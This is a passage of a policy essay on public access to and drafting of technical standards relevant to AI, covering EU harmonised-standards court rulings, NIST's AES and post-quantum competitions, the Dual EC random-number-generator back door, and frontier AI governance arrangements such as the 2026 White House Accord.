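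A regulator could refuse to make a specification binding unless the standards body releases the working files, including the world model, with permission to run, alter and republish them. It could pay for the drafting through the royalty that the Congressional Research Service describes. The current "reasonably available" test requires much less, because an agency can meet it with a document that people can buy and read but not run.

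## Access to harmonised standards in the European Union

The European dispute began when people asked the authorities for a copy of a standard, whereas the American courts had to decide whether people who already had a copy could post it. EU Regulation 1049/2001 lets citizens and residents request documents that the EU institutions hold, including the harmonised standards in the European Commission's files. Whether the Commission must release them depends partly on whether a text written by a private committee is law.

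### The cracked building that made standards part of EU law

In 2005 James Elliott Construction put up a building in Ireland on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued, and the courts had to consider whether the stone met an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European one, EN 13242:2002. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the European standard.

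The Court of Justice can interpret only EU law, so in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) it first had to decide whether the standard was EU law. The Court held that it was. CEN, a private body, had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and to implement a directive, and the standard had legal effect only because the Commission had published a reference to it.

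The judges limited the ruling's practical effect. The Irish courts did not have to use the standard's test method in a contract dispute, and the presumption of conformity, which helps products cross borders, did not settle whether the stone was good enough for this buyer.

The ruling still took some power from the committee, because judges can now decide what its clauses mean. If two laboratories read a definition in an AI standard differently, a national court could refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. A truly formal specification would leave less to interpret, but judges might still have to decide whether its world model fits the case before them.

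*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that the phrase "part of EU law" referred only to the Court's jurisdiction. On that view, judges can interpret a standard as law even if everyone else has to buy a copy.

### Why the General Court refused access

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit already in a dispute with ASTM in the United States, and the Irish non-profit Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards. Three of the standards covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth was part of a test for nickel released from coated objects. The Commission refused, citing an exception for documents whose disclosure would harm somebody's commercial interests, including copyright, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them.

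The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal on 14 July 2021. It thought the standards looked original enough for copyright and that the Commission did not have to investigate further. Selling standards was a vital part of CEN's business, so free copies would damage that business.

The non-profits replied that people must be able to read the law without paying. The General Court answered that EU legislation provides for publishing only a reference to each standard, and that *James Elliott* had left this system in place. It also gave free access less weight than the public interest in keeping the system working, because common standards help goods move between countries and guarantee a minimum level of safety.

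Under this reasoning, standards would not exist unless they could be sold. That may be true for some standards bodies, but the court did not require figures showing how much drafting would stop without sales, and American judges later found little proof of serious losses.

### How the Court of Justice reached the opposite result

On appeal, Medina (2023), in *Opinion of Advocate General Medina*, advised the Court of Justice to reject the copyright claim itself. (An advocate general gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules.) The judges agreed with her about the outcome but took a more cautious route. Alexandru Soroiu sets out their reasoning by paragraph in Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024), and the main steps in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) were these:

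1. The EU treaties give citizens a right to see the institutions' documents. The Commission may refuse in order to protect a third party's copyright, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.
2. CEN drafts the standards, but the Commission requests the work, helps to pay for it, supervises it and decides whether to cite the result. Its decision to cite a standard brings the text into EU law.
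3. A cited standard has real legal effects. EU chemicals law requires the use of the nickel standard. Toy makers may depart from the toy standards, but proving safety in another way can be "difficult, or even impossible" for a business.
4. The standards therefore spell out rights and duties, and people need them to check whether a product meets the law.
5. The rule of law requires free access to the law, and openness lets citizens hold the institutions to account. Together these principles create an overriding public interest.

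On 5 March 2024, the Court set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the refusal.

The third step matters most for AI, whose standards are voluntary in the same sense as the toy standards. The Court looked at how much choice companies have in practice. By that reasoning, the Commission should have to release EN 18286, the AI quality management standard it cited in October, to anyone who asks.

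*Harmonized Standards in the Public Domain* argues that the Court went too far. According to the study, the standards are private documents that happen to be in the Commission's possession, the judges stretched the idea of an overriding interest beyond their earlier case law, and the ruling poses risks for competition. The objection that the documents are private is weaker because the Commission requested them and gave them legal effect by citing them.

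### Copyright and publication remain unsettled

The Court found it unnecessary to decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. Under Regulation 1049/2001, copyright can still limit what people do with a document they receive. Someone who gets a standard from the Commission can therefore read it, but may not be free to post it or publish a corrected version. EU law has no general fair-use defence like the American one, only a list of specific exceptions.

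CEN and CENELEC say the judgment does not affect their copyright. Soroiu thinks the Court implicitly decided otherwise, because control over copying would defeat free access and because the judges came close to treating the standards as the Commission's own work. His argument is reasonable as a prediction, but the standards bodies' position is closer to what the Court decided, since a right to read a text can exist without a right to copy it.

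The second open question is whether the EU must publish the standards or may wait for requests. A 2022 case about cigarettes is relevant. EU law limits the tar and nicotine a cigarette may emit and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation pointed out that the testing machine leaves open the tiny ventilation holes in the filter, which smokers partly cover with their fingers and lips. Smokers therefore inhale more than the machine records.

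The Court of Justice held that the ISO methods could not bind the public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal. The methods could still bind manufacturers who had access to the official text. Soroiu infers that harmonised standards also need full publication, since they affect people other than manufacturers. He accepts, however, that the 2024 judgment ordered only disclosure on request.

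The Commission has since read the Court's rulings fairly broadly. The head of its standards policy unit, Guillaume Roty, said at a hearing in March 2026 that under these rulings standards should be public, free and accessible, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body.

### The action by ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sued the Commission in the General Court on 6 December 2024, seeking to annul a decision of 27 September 2024 that gave the public access to their international standards. The notice of the action, *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), lists three pleas, each with several grounds.

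In their first plea, ISO and IEC argue that the 2024 judgment concerned only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission should have asked separately whether the public interest in reading an international standard outweighs the damage to its owner. This argument is hard to accept where a harmonised standard copies the international text word for word, because releasing the harmonised standard also releases the international text. It is more convincing where the European text only mentions an ISO document.

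ISO and IEC make a potentially stronger argument in the same plea. Regulation 1049/2001 requires the institutions to refuse access if disclosure would undermine the EU's international relations, even if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. ISO and IEC argue that this exception applies because World Trade Organization agreements rely on their standards to reduce trade barriers. If the judges agreed, the rule-of-law reasoning that decided the toy case would not help those seeking access. But it would be difficult to show that free copies in Europe would harm relations with other countries, rather than just the income of ISO and IEC.

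In their second plea, ISO and IEC say the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation and released it to anyone in the world, even people whom EU law does not govern. They could win on compensation without reversing the principle of access, and the EU would then have to pay them. In their third plea, they say the Commission should first have consulted them and weighed the interests involved. Winning on that ground alone might change little, because the Commission could consult them and then make the same decision again.

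As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a judgment.

### Why ISO and IEC texts matter for AI

The long-standing Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC link European and international drafting of standards. Eurosmart, an industry association, cites both in its *Feedback on the revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 & the Standardisation Strategy* as evidence that Europe keeps its standards as close as possible to international ones. Soroiu notes that harmonised standards often copy ISO and IEC texts in full or in part and frequently refer to others.

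The European AI committee, JTC 21, has also adopted several ISO/IEC documents as European standards, and its work programme has included a joint standard on how AI systems should log events. Even where it writes its own text, as with quality management, its experts use ideas and terms from the international documents.

Free access to a standard could be much less useful if the standard refers to others that aren't free. Suppose a free European standard limits the infusion pump to 10 ml in any hour, "measured according to ISO standard P", and standard P costs €150. If standard P mistakenly counts each clock hour separately, someone who reads only the free standard would see a sensible limit and miss the flaw.

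If ISO and IEC win, JTC 21 could pay for a licence to put the relevant clauses into its own freely available text, keep referring to paid documents, or write its own versions. The last option would give the public the best access, but it would be slow, and the AI standards are already late. It would also leave companies that sell worldwide with two sets of definitions to follow.

### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

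On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 one. The table compares the proposal's main changes with current practice. It draws on *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) from EUbusiness, *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile* from the Romanian newspaper Gândul, and *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ.

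| Subject | Current practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to harmonised standards | Buy a copy, or request one from the Commission | Free through online repositories |
| Average time to develop a standard | Six years | Four years |
| Bodies the Commission can ask | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | Other designated bodies too, for urgent or highly specialised work |
| Names of participants | No general public list | A published list for each standard |
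| Common specifications | Conditions vary between laws | A clarified role as a targeted fallback |

About 3,650 of Europe's roughly 27,000 standards (13.5%) are harmonised, so most of the catalogue would stay on sale. With the repositories, people would no longer have to ask for a copy of a harmonised standard, but the repositories alone would not determine what readers may do with it. Before the proposal appeared, CEN and CENELEC (2025) accepted "free readability" of harmonised standards but wanted to keep their copyright. A read-only website would suit them, but it wouldn't let a researcher run a formal specification in a verifier.

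The proposed four-year average is a modest goal for AI. JTC 21's risk management standard is due about four years after the Commission's first request, so it would roughly meet that goal and still miss the AI Act's original deadline.

The Commission also wants to let companies use interim documents to support conformity before the full standard is ready. This could help companies that would otherwise have a legal duty but no recognised way to meet it. But CEN can adopt a technical specification, its lighter type of document, without the public enquiry that a full standard needs. If technical specifications become the quick route for AI, outsiders may see the rules only after companies have started to rely on them.

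Letting the Commission send requests to other organisations could be the change that most affects who writes the specifications. Eunews reports that the Commission would first have to consult the existing European bodies. A specialised group might well write a better formal specification than a general committee, since few standards experts work with proofs. Much would depend on who may join the group and whether members have to pay to take part.

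The list of participants would help most if it named employers and consultants' clients, which the public still cannot find out for JTC 21.

The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. EU legislation of this size often takes well over a year to pass, so the new rules may not apply when the first high-risk AI duties begin in December 2027.

### How the affected groups reacted

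OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal on 7 October. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expects easier access to the system to benefit open-source communities in particular. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ thinks the opening to other organisations may be the most important change, because many leading software standards already come from bodies outside the official three. It is less happy about common specifications, for which an earlier Commission proposal, Omnibus IV, contains a different procedure. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants a single set of rules that keeps common specifications as a last resort.

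*Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, also recommends using common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, and says their drafting needs clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. This is a fair warning for anyone who prefers that regulators write the specifications, because outsiders might have less influence on a text by Commission officials than on a committee's draft, even though the text would be free to read.

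Three organisations that represent small firms, SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, had a more mixed response, given in a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They like the move towards machine-readable formats and the interim documents, which could give small companies a presumption of conformity sooner. But they worry that Europe will have competing sets of rules if the Commission turns too readily to common specifications or newly designated bodies.

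They also fear that their own role will shrink, because the proposal seems to limit their publicly supported work to standards that the Commission has requested. They also want to influence standards that matter to business for other reasons. On 3 December they returned to the subject in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which supports the proposal's aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms.

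### Who would pay for the free copies

The small-business groups warn that free access will create costs for parts of the system, and that the money to cover them must not come from the budget that sends their experts to committees. If it did, a small manufacturer would save the price of a standard but could lose the expert who argues for a rule it can afford to follow.

According to Gândul, the Commission answers that harmonised standards bring in only a small part of the European standards bodies' income. It points to the telecommunications body ETSI, which already provides its standards for free, and suggests that new digital services could replace some of the lost sales.

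The first answer may understate the problem for national bodies. These bodies, such as Germany's DIN, sell the standards, and their dependence on sales probably varies a lot. Harmonised standards could also account for more than 13.5% of sales, because companies have a legal reason to buy them.

ETSI shows that a large standards body can survive without selling its standards. CircleID's *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge*, a column by a determined opponent of paywalls, counts more than 60,000 ETSI standards that anyone can read online. It says that such bodies rely on funding from participants. Telecommunications companies can afford that, but if CEN raised its membership fees to replace sales revenue, the public could read more standards while fewer groups could afford to help write them. The Commission's proposal would instead require national bodies to lower the cost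 of participation for small firms, which would leave those bodies with more lost revenue to replace.

Alternatively, public money could fund the standards bodies. The Commission expects the whole reform to save companies about €300 million a year in compliance costs, so in principle those who gain could compensate the bodies through a levy or taxes. But the EU might also have to pay ISO, IEC and other owners of rights in the texts. Soroiu cites another commentator's warning that compensating all of them could be too expensive.

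### China's rule on mandatory standards

Article 17 of China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, requires mandatory standards to be open to the public free of charge. For recommended standards, it requires the state only to promote free access. The government approves the mandatory national standards, which cover matters such as health, safety and national security, and nobody may make, sell or import products that violate them. One of these standards, GB 45438-2025, already covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

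The Chinese rule is clear, but it depends on how a standard is labelled. A European harmonised standard is formally voluntary, so a rule like Article 17 would probably treat it as recommended and give nobody a firm right to read it for free. The Court of Justice protected readers better by asking how hard it is for companies to avoid a standard.

China also has to deal with ISO and IEC copyright. The government's national standards website has let visitors download mandatory standards of Chinese origin, but only read on screen those that adopt international texts. For recommended standards based on international texts, it has shown only the catalogue entry.

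## Cryptography: public competition and comment on a mathematical standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes its encryption standards online for free, whereas people in Europe and America have gone to court for the right to read or copy other technical standards that the law relies on. Other federal agencies must follow NIST's standards when they protect unclassified data. The standards are also close to formal specifications, because they define each step of a calculation exactly enough for two people to program it independently and get the same result.

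### Why NIST asked outsiders to design a cipher

In 1993 the US government announced SKIPJACK, a cipher (a method of scrambling data with a secret key) for a chip that would let officials with a court order decrypt messages. The cipher was classified, so the government asked five experts to examine and vouch for it. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few critics changed their minds, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021). In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the system for recovering keys.

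The older public standard, DES, was also becoming insecure. Its key had only 56 bits, and in 1997 volunteers found one by trying keys on thousands of computers for 96 days. The next year, a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. NIST had few cryptographers and no money for outside research, so Smid and his colleagues proposed a contest for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The winner would receive the honour, and other cryptographers would have interesting ciphers to attack and write papers about.

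NIST published draft criteria in January 1997, revised them after public comments and a workshop, and called for entries in September. It ranked security first, followed by cost and how well the cipher suited different devices. Each team had to submit a full written specification, source code, an analysis of known attacks and a promise that anyone could use its cipher for free if it won.

People had argued about the DES key size for twenty years. NIST looked for a size that nobody would call too small and that wouldn't slow computers down much, and the final rules required 128, 192 and 256 bits. Someone trying 128-bit keys one by one needs 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which will stay out of reach for decades. NIST could therefore avoid a fight over its main parameter with little loss of speed. Someone setting a dose limit or a permitted accident rate can't do that, because a stricter number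 usually leaves somebody worse off.

### Fifteen candidates and the attacks on them

NIST received 21 entries. The 15 complete ones came from twelve countries. At the first conference, in August 1998, Deutsche Telekom revealed its cipher Magenta to the other participants. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), dated the same day, describes an attack on the cipher. Four of the six attackers belonged to rival teams.

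*Status Report on the First Round of the Development* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists serious attacks on five candidates. One attack on Magenta needed 2⁹⁷ steps, about a billionth of the work of trying every 128-bit key. Nobody could have carried it out, but it showed that the cipher was much weaker than its key size implied. NIST checked this attack and another on LOKI97, and confirmed by statistical tests that a third cipher had many keys that did the same thing. It dropped all five candidates, which were also among the slowest.

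Attendees at the second conference, in Rome, had reached much the same view. In an unofficial poll, the five ciphers with serious attacks came last, and the five that NIST later chose as finalists came first. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 77 votes in favour and one against.

### Choosing between five sound designs

Each finalist scrambles data in repeated rounds. Cryptographers broke versions with fewer rounds, but nobody broke a full finalist. The table gives the longest versions attacked, with figures from *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001).

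| Finalist | Full number of rounds | Longest version attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 in the core | 11, without the outer layers |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 |

The ratios are only a rough guide, because rounds differ between designs and the most studied cipher tends to look worst. The attack on nine rounds of Rijndael also assumed that the attacker could obtain messages encrypted under 255 other keys related to the secret one. Still, Serpent seemed to have a much larger security margin than Rijndael, which was faster.

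Research on attacks could not settle how much speed was worth giving up for a larger security margin. NIST considered scoring the finalists with a weighted formula, but rejected the idea because many criteria were subjective and commenters disagreed about the weights. Its staff also worried that a scoring system introduced without much public discussion would look unfair. They made an overall judgement instead and published their reasons at length.

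NIST also turned down some popular suggestions. Several commenters wanted more rounds in Rijndael or RC6, but they disagreed on how many, and a change would have made much of the speed testing useless. NIST chose to standardise one cipher rather than several, as a large majority at its third conference had wanted.

In the second round of the competition alone, NIST received 37 papers and 136 sets of comments, and posted them all online. It picked Rijndael in October 2000 for its combination of security, performance, efficiency, ease of implementation and flexibility. The draft standard then went through an ordinary 90-day comment period, and NIST published the final text on 26 November 2001, almost five years after the first announcement. The public supplied designs and evidence, but NIST decided how to weigh them.

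### Post-quantum cryptography and the late failure of SIKE

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods used to agree on secret keys and sign messages. In December 2016 NIST opened another competition to find replacements. It accepted 69 entries for the first round, chose four algorithms in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024. Of these three, ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

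This competition came closer to a bad outcome. Early in 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, lasted longer. NIST kept it for a fourth round of study in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered the key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that cryptographers working on SIKE had overlooked.

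The process worked in that researchers broke SIKE before it became a standard. But experts had been examining SIKE in the competition for almost five years, so a long public review is only moderate evidence that a design is safe. A security proof wouldn't have helped much either, because proofs for such systems show that an attacker must solve a problem cryptographers believe is hard, and here that belief was wrong.

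NIST has since added protection against such surprises. It had decided against a backup cipher for AES, partly because manufacturers expected customers to require both ciphers in their products. In March 2025, it chose HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### Specifications that a computer can run

NIST's standards are exact, but their official form is a document with prose, formulas and pseudocode. The software company Galois maintains *cryptol specs*, a free collection of executable versions of AES, ML-KEM, ML-DSA and other algorithms, written in a language designed for the purpose. Its permissive licence allows outsiders to run and alter the files, which they often can't do with standards behind a paywall or on a read-only website. If Galois has made a mistake in translation, the NIST document remains the official standard.

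A proposal for a NIST workshop, *Cryptographic validation beyond implementation correctness*, goes further and recommends stating the security goals in the specification itself and checking by machine that the version programmers work from still achieves them. This would bring specifications closer to what proponents of guaranteed safe AI want, because running a specification shows only what an algorithm does, while verification also requires a statement of what the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

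*Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Regenscheid, 2026) describes two NIST validation programmes, one for algorithms and one for whole products, which also guide federal purchasing. The product reviews have struggled to keep pace, and *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues) describes ongoing work to automate them. A law requiring proofs for AI systems could face the same bottleneck if people had to read every file.

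### How two constants could hide a back door

NIST's worst failure involved Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a random-number generator it standardised in June 2006. This kind of generator stretches a small secret seed into a long stream of numbers. Software uses some of these numbers as secret keys, so anyone who can predict the stream can read most of what the keys protect.

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is quick, but if someone has only the starting point and the result, finding the multiplier is beyond any computer today. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and repeats three steps:

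1. It multiplies P by the state and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as a number r.
2. It multiplies Q by r and outputs the horizontal coordinate, leaving off the first 16 bits.
3. It multiplies P by r and keeps the horizontal coordinate as its next state.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number e for which P = e × Q. Then e × (r × Q) = r × P, so multiplying the point behind the output by e gives the next state. To recover the 16 missing bits, the attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities, of which about half give a point on the curve, and checks which of the resulting states predicts the next piece of output. Shumow and Ferguson tested this in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state every time.

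The trick also works with small whole numbers. Let Q = 7 and e = 3, so P = 21, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. If the state is 5, then r is the remainder of 5 × 21 = 105, which is 4. The generator outputs 4 × 7 = 28 and moves to the state 4 × 21 = 84. An attacker who knows e and sees 28 can multiply it by 3 to get the new state, 84, and then calculate every later output, starting with 26. Anyone could work out e from numbers like these by simple arithmetic, but on the curve, probably only someone who had built the points around e would know it.

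As with the flaw in TCAS II, formally checking that a product followed the standard would not have revealed the problem, and the constants would have looked like any other long numbers in the text.

### The warnings before and after 2006

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, supplied both the generator and its constants. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstructed much of the history from released documents in *Dual EC*. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on a private standards committee where the constant Q came from. The colleague answered that Q was in effect the public half of a random secret key. He added that Q could have been generated in a more standard way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and told him not to discuss it publicly.

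The committee learned of the possible back door in 2005. Both it and NIST responded by adding an optional method for generating new constants. This did little good, because products still had to include the NSA's constants to get NIST's certificate.

NIST opened its own draft for comment in December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks. In March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen sent in a paper showing that the output was noticeably uneven, a basic defect in a random-number generator. Two Dutch researchers improved on his result in May. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the defect. Gjøsteen had missed the deadline, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on two other late comments. Outputting far fewer bits at each step, the obvious repair, would also have closed the back door.

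Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, described the attack at a conference in August 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of putting in a back door on purpose, and that they didn't know whether the designer had the secret number e. In November, security expert Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the problem to a wider audience. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

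Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that, but more than 50 certified products included it, and it was the default in a widely sold library from the company RSA. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm the back door. Within days NIST told people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, according to *Dual EC DRBG*.

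Nobody has published e, so the case against the NSA, though strong, rests on leaked documents and on the agency's odd behaviour over Q. Whether the agency ever used the back door hardly matters for judging public comment. Outsiders had free access to the text, found the defects and explained them clearly, but the standard changed only after a leak six years later.

### What the review of NIST recommended

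NIST asked its advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommends open competitions where appropriate, better records, more cryptographers on staff and the freedom to reject the NSA's advice. Edward Felten of Princeton University, one of the reviewers, said that NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time of the decision and had largely relied on the NSA.

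Felten also reports that, according to a NIST employee, NIST's mistake was to consider only how likely a back door was, when it should have asked whether a standard should contain any algorithm in which one was possible. That test puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the constants. Felten suggested that NIST could have picked new points in a public ceremony, so that everyone could see that nobody had chosen them to create a back door.

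He also objected to NIST standards that refer to private documents. One such standard, for encrypting storage devices, refers to a specification from the engineering society IEEE. A version of the specification was free during the comment period, but researchers had to pay for it afterwards.

*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) describes the changes that followed. NIST would name every co-author, including those from the NSA, whom earlier documents had sometimes credited only in the acknowledgements. It would publish all formal comments and answer each one in public, and it planned to keep an address open for comments outside the official period. Kelsey thought these measures might help but mostly weren't enough without more expertise and a different culture. He may well be right, since a determined agency could still publish a poor answer to a good objection.

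NIST has made some use of the newer process. It finished a standard for small devices in August 2025 after several years of public review, according to Design & Reuse (2025). In September 2025, NIST announced another revision of the publication that once contained Dual EC and invited comments on all of it for two months.

### What ordinary notice and comment requires

Most federal rules go through notice and comment, without a competition. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency hasn't answered the significant comments on its draft. NIST also uses notice and comment for its formal federal standards, although the law doesn't require it to.

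The regulator has to answer objections, but it doesn't have to agree with them. If an engineer showed that the world model of an infusion pump was false because tubes can kink, the regulator would have to respond to the point. If 100,000 people wrote that they opposed the rule, it could note their opposition and proceed. Large improvements are also hard to make at this stage. A final rule has to be a fairly predictable outgrowth of the proposal, so an agency that accepts a radical objection may have to start again with a new draft.

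Businesses use the procedure most effectively. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent over half the comments, and agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. The study found no similar effect for other groups. This doesn't prove that agencies favoured companies unfairly, since company engineers may have sent more useful comments, but the result is much the same for the people a rule is meant to protect.

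The best-known breakdown of public comment came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, which favoured repeal, and many used the names of real people who had never agreed. The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

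Ryan Singel of Stanford University identified about 800,000 comments that weren't copies of a form letter and found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal. The commission repealed the rules anyway, which it was entitled to do because a comment period isn't a vote.

### Whether the method would work for AI safety

In the AES competition, NIST could check the attack on Magenta without knowing or trusting the people who sent it, so sending it many times or under fake names would not have made it more convincing. Some objections to an AI specification could also be checked without trusting their source. If someone finds a delivery schedule that meets the published pump rule and still gives a double dose, anyone with a verifier can confirm it. An objection that the permitted accident rate is too high can't be confirmed this way, and campaigns can manufacture such comments in bulk.

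Cryptographers also agreed that a cipher fails if someone can break it with much less work than trying every key. People could probably agree on a similar test for narrow properties of AI systems, such as keeping intruders out of a computer. They have no such test for harmful advice or unfair treatment, so experts could spend years commenting on a draft without showing one another to be wrong.

The competitors' motives would be harder to reproduce. Only one cipher could win, so each team gained by finding faults in the others' ciphers. AI developers who all have to meet the same specification gain from a lenient one, so they have little reason to point out that a limit is too weak. A regulator could create some of that rivalry by inviting competing specifications from independent teams and paying for faults found in any of them. It would also have to publish the world models, and much of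 the data needed to test them belongs to the developers.

AES took almost five years to standardize and the first post-quantum standards nearly eight, while AI companies release new models several times a year. This matters less than it might seem, because a specification can outlast the systems it applies to, as AES has outlasted the computers of 2001. Public competition therefore suits a stable property, such as who may log in, much better than a rule that has to name the latest kind of attack.

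The regulator would need its own experts. NIST did well with AES, where its staff could judge the arguments, and badly with Dual EC, where they couldn't. An AI regulator that relied on developers to explain their own specifications would be in the same position as NIST was with Dual EC, however many comments it received.

A regulator could easily copy one safeguard by refusing any parameter whose author won't show publicly where it came from. Under that rule, Dual EC would have needed a new Q to become a standard. The UN's committee on automated lane keeping would also have had to explain, in the regulation itself, why its model driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk.

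## Frontier AI rules: companies and appointed experts write the standards

NIST opened its competitions to cryptographers everywhere, but governments that want rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have mostly left the drafting to developers or government-appointed experts.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standards | Who can reject them | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (2026) | The companies that signed it | Nobody outside the companies | Nothing in law |
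| California's SB 53 (2025) | Each large developer | Nobody in advance | The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Each large developer | Apparently nobody in advance, though a state office can make rules | The same duty, plus the office's rules |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Appointed experts, with each developer adding its own limits | The European Commission and a board of member states | The AI Act, with the code as one way to show compliance |

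### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The agreement has 308 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* (2026). The National Law Review describes its four layers of controls and audits:

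1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
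4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for their promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. They add that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

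The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after its AI task force met the six companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
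| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They could also start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

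The announcement doesn't specify who writes those standards. The White House called them "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The most natural reading is that each company writes its own, and no agency has to approve them. The Accord also has no common testing method or rules on who counts as an independent auditor. Two companies could therefore both report clean audits even if one's standard was much weaker than the other's.

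The task force may want a larger role later. In October its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government was "not just going to sit around" waiting for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that officials could verify compliance and pursue enforcement, and pointed to existing product-liability law. Someone harmed by a company's model might then cite the company's failure to follow its own written standard as evidence of carelessness in court, which would give the company's lawyers a reason to keep the standard vague.

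### The companies' planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has yet explained what the body could do to a member that ignored its standards.

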